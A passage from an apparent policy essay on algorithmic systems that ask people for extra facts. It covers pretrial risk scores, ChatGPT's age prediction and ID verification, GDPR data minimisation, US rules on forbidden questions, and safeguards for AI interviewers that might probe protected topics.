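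Records alone don't predict very well either. DeMichele and colleagues' 2018 evaluation of the PSA in Kentucky found an AUC of about 0.65 for each of the three outcomes, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The PSA's scoring ignores why someone missed court. Anyone who missed two or more court dates in the past two years gets 4 of a possible 7 points for the risk of missing another, whether they were in hospital on both days or had left the state. Asking why they missed court would distinguish these cases, and a hospital letter could confirm the answer. With the PSA, the defendant has to rely on a lawyer to tell the judge, who can then disregard the score.

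In a pretrial interview, a truthful answer about drugs can be a confession, a danger that job applicants and patients don't face. The interview may take place within hours of the arrest, before the defendant has talked to a lawyer at length. In federal cases, a statute makes defendants' statements to pretrial officers confidential and generally bars prosecutors from using them to prove guilt, but several federal appeals courts have let prosecutors use them to attack a defendant's credibility at trial. State protections vary. A cautious lawyer may therefore advise a client to say nothing, and the judge then hears less about the job, home and family that might have justified release.

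The PSA removes this dilemma by taking away both choices. Defendants can't incriminate themselves through it, but they also can't decline to take part or add a fact. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how well the hearing that follows makes up for those limits, and bail hearings are often short.

### Disputing a chatbot's guess about age

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) announced a version of the chatbot with stronger protections for people aged 13 to 17. OpenAI automatically puts users in this version if they state an age in that range or if a model estimates that they are under 18. The model's inputs include the topics users discuss, the times of day they use ChatGPT and the age of their account. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* lists the user's stated age as another input. The model's estimate can override the stated age, so an adult who gave a correct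 date of birth when signing up may still be put in the teenage version.

This is a sensible way to treat an answer that is easy to fake, since many teenagers would claim to be 18 if that were enough. But it also means that honest adults have to prove their age to correct the model, because stating it isn't enough.

OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* explains how people can verify their age. The company Persona asks for a live selfie, a government identity document or both, depending on the country. In Italy it may require both. The document must show the person's name, date of birth and photograph, but people may cover identity numbers. Persona deletes the images within seven days. OpenAI receives a date of birth or an estimated age and never sees the document. Once people have verified their age, OpenAI stops running the prediction on their account, so adults who don't want a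 model to analyse their habits can avoid it by giving Persona a selfie or identity document.

Refusing has milder consequences here than in a job interview. The user keeps the account, without advertisements, but the chatbot limits graphic violence, sexual role-play and some other content. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adult users who resented having to supply more personal details because the chatbot had misjudged their age. When OpenAI announced the plan, it conceded that asking for identity documents was "a privacy compromise for adults" (quoted in 404 Media's *ChatGPT Will Guess Your Age and Might Require ID for Age Verification*), but considered it worthwhile.

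OpenAI acknowledges on the help page that the predictions are imperfect but gives no error rates. The best-known figure comes from a Wall Street Journal investigation, which found that the system had misclassified minors as adults in about 12 percent of cases. Keegan, in *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI*, and the news site The Decoder both summarise the investigation. The Decoder also puts the number of weekly users under 18 at about 100 million. If the same error rate applied to all of them, the system would treat about 12 million as adults. OpenAI may have improved the model since.

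That figure doesn't measure how often the system mistakes adults for teenagers, which matters just as much to the people who have to prove their age. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 users are under 18 and the system catches 88 of them. If it also flagged 5 percent of the 900 adults (an invented rate), it would put 45 adults in the teenage version, about a third of everyone there. Catching more teenagers would usually mean wrongly flagging more adults.

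The dispute procedure will mostly correct only one of these errors, because adults placed in the teenage version have a reason to complain. A 15-year-old classified as an adult can also ask for a check, as OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18* explains, but would do so only if they wanted the restrictions back. The number of successful disputes therefore wouldn't show how many teenagers are misclassified as adults. According to Common Sense Media's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, the public doesn't know how well OpenAI detects teenagers who gave a false age.

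### One more fact under European law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purpose, a principle called data minimisation. In January 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a French railway company could not oblige customers to state whether they were "Monsieur" or "Madame" just to personalise its messages, because a neutral greeting would do.

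A system that asks for one more fact can easily conflict with this principle, since nobody knows beforehand whether the answer will matter. In the earlier hospital example, question A spared 40 of 100 patients a treatment, but the other 60 disclosed personal information and were treated as before. A hospital could reasonably defend question A by its average benefit. It would have more trouble defending question B, which was slightly informative but changed nobody's treatment. Expected information gain is therefore a poor legal argument by itself, much weaker than a measured improvement in decisions of the kind that opt-in systems calculate before they ask.

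Data minimisation doesn't always count against asking. The data must also be adequate, and a model that assesses a transgender man's heart health without information about his testosterone arguably fails that requirement. Asking a few people a relevant question also collects less data than putting it on everyone's form. Minimisation is still a problem during development, because the standard methods learn which questions to skip from records in which people answered all of them.

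The GDPR prohibits the use of data about health, sex life, sexual orientation, ethnic origin, religion, political opinions, trade union membership and genetics, as well as biometric data used to identify someone, unless an exception applies. Medical care is one exception, so a hospital can ask about hormones. A lender would normally need the applicant's explicit consent, which is valid only if the applicant can refuse without being worse off. That is hard to guarantee when not answering lowers the applicant's score. In 2022 the Court of Justice held that the prohibition also covers facts that reveal protected information indirectly, such as a spouse's name, which can disclose someone's sexual orientation.

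The GDPR also restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects. When a contract or explicit consent justifies such a decision, the person has the right to human intervention, to express their view and to contest the result. The EU Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that a credit score can itself count as such a decision if the lender relies on it heavily. In 2025 it added that people are entitled to an explanation they can understand of how their data led to the result.

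The right to express a view is weaker than a right to supply missing facts. It doesn't oblige anyone to ask, so it is of little use to people who don't know what is relevant. The model may also have no input for what they say, so a human reviewer must decide how much it should count. The right may not apply at all where a human makes the decision from the start, as the recruiters did in the Philippines. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed making automated decisions easier to justify when they are needed for a contract, but its proposal left the right to express a view in place.

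### Forbidden questions in American law

The United States has no general equivalent of data minimisation. Federal law instead bans particular questions in particular settings.

| Rule | Whom it covers | Generally forbidden | Generally allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation B | Lenders | Asking about race, colour, religion, national origin, sex or plans to have children | Asking about the number and ages of dependants, if the lender asks everyone |
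| Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act | Employers and health insurers | Employers asking for genetic tests or family medical history; insurers asking for them to set premiums | Narrow exceptions, such as some voluntary wellness programmes |
| Americans with Disabilities Act | Employers, before a job offer | Asking whether an applicant has a disability, or how severe it is | Asking whether the applicant can do specific tasks |

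After making a job offer, an employer may ask medical questions if it asks everyone entering the same kind of job. The law on genetic information does not let employers start asking once they have made an offer. It also does not cover life insurers, which leaves large gaps.

Regulation B has two unusually careful rules about how lenders ask for information. A lender may ask whether an applicant's income comes from alimony or child support only after explaining that the applicant needn't reveal such income unless they want the lender to count it. Mortgage lenders must ask about race and sex so that regulators can look for discrimination, but applicants may refuse to answer, and the lender may not use the answers in its lending decision.

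### Questions that nobody wrote in advance

These rules are easiest to follow with a printed form, because a lawyer can review it once. A language model that words its own questions may produce a different interview for every applicant. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment, warns that a fluent conversation can still go beyond what the applicant has agreed to.

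A model can infer a forbidden fact from the answers to other questions. Suppose 100 of 1,000 loan applicants are planning to have a child, and a model asks everyone whether they expect to work fewer hours next year. If 80 of those 100 say yes, along with 45 of the other 900, then someone who says yes has a 64 percent chance of planning a child, up from 10 percent. A lender has a fair reason to ask about future income. But a system that chooses questions by information gain would tend to choose this one even if hours of work had no bearing on repayment, as long as planning a child did.

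American protection against such indirect discrimination may also be weakening. In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed that Regulation B should no longer cover lending policies that look neutral but have unequal effects. The proposal would not change the list of forbidden questions.

People also volunteer protected facts. An AI interviewer might ask an applicant about a year without work, a follow-up that the Philippine recruiters' guide encouraged, and the applicant might reply that she was having chemotherapy. American employers do not break the law by hearing this. They can then ask whether she needs an adjustment to do the job, if they have reason to think so, but not about her prognosis. Similarly, an employer who learns by chance that an applicant's mother has a hereditary disease has not broken the rules on genetic information, but may not ask probing questions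 about the rest of the family.

Adaptive systems are designed to ask follow-up questions. The chemotherapy is surprising, it may predict absence, and the model is uncertain about it, so another question has high expected information gain. Unless its developers prevent it, the system will tend to ask more about the very subjects on which the law requires it to stop.

The simplest precaution is to let the model choose from questions that people have reviewed, and reword them only within limits. This makes the model less flexible but perhaps not much less accurate, since fixed lists did about as well as individually chosen questions in several of the tests on stored records and in the trial of symptom chatbots. Developers who want free wording can have a second program check each question before it reaches the applicant, and can make the model leave a subject as soon as someone mentions a protected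 fact. Before launch, developers can simulate thousands of applicants who mention an illness or a pregnancy, and count how often the model pursues it.

Asking whether an applicant can meet a requirement, without asking for the reasons behind her answer, also avoids many problems. "Can you work night shifts?" gives an employer what it needs, and the applicant doesn't have to explain that she takes medication in the evening. Similarly, a program could record that an applicant gave a satisfactory reason for a gap in her CV. If it only removed the word "chemotherapy" from the transcript, the recruiter would see an unexplained year, which might hurt her more than the explanation would. The program would also have to edit the audio, because the recruiters in the Philippines could listen to the recordings.

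Indirect questions are harder to detect. Developers can check whether the answer still helps predict the outcome among people for whom the protected fact is the same. In the lending example, they would look separately at applicants who are planning a child and those who are not. If expected hours predict repayment in neither group, the question helps only because it reveals family plans, and developers should remove it. The test requires data on the protected fact, which the lender may be forbidden to collect. Regulation B has an exception that lets lenders ask about some protected traits to test themselves for discrimination. A developer can also run the check on paid volunteers whose answers are never used in lending decisions.

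### Keeping the answers

People who answer a question for one prediction have usually not considered what else their answer could be used to predict. Conversations are tempting to reuse because they contain much more than the system asked for. The recruiting firm in the Philippines gave Jabarian and Henkel verbatim transcripts for 34,109 applications, and a language model then removed personal details. An ethics committee had approved that study. Aka and colleagues used interviews with 4,372 earlier candidates to train models that predict who will pass a final interview. Both uses taught researchers something valuable about AI interviews, but an employer could use the same material to predict who will join a union or fall ill.

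Under the GDPR, an organisation may reuse personal data only for purposes compatible with the original one, unless it gets new consent or a law permits the reuse. It may keep the data only as long as it needs them. American law is more piecemeal, with different rules for different fields. Employers must store applicants' medical information separately from other files. Lenders may keep information about a protected characteristic that an applicant volunteered, but may not use it against them.

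Developers often cannot delete everything quickly, and doing so is not always in people's interest. Regulation B requires lenders to keep most consumer applications for 25 months so that applicants who suspect discrimination have evidence. Someone who contests a decision will also want a record of what the system asked and how it understood the reply. Developers can keep the transcript in restricted storage for disputes and audits, while the predictive model stores only the fact it used, such as "can work nights". The age checks for ChatGPT go further by having a separate company handle passports, so the company that makes the decision never holds them.

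Developers should ask separately for permission to train the next version of the model on people's answers, because this is a different purpose from making the prediction. The best time to ask is after the prediction, when the person knows that refusing cannot affect the result. Those who agree will not be typical of everyone who answered, so the training data will be somewhat biased, as in other opt-in systems. Asking applicants to agree before the interview would yield more data, but many would feel that they had no choice.
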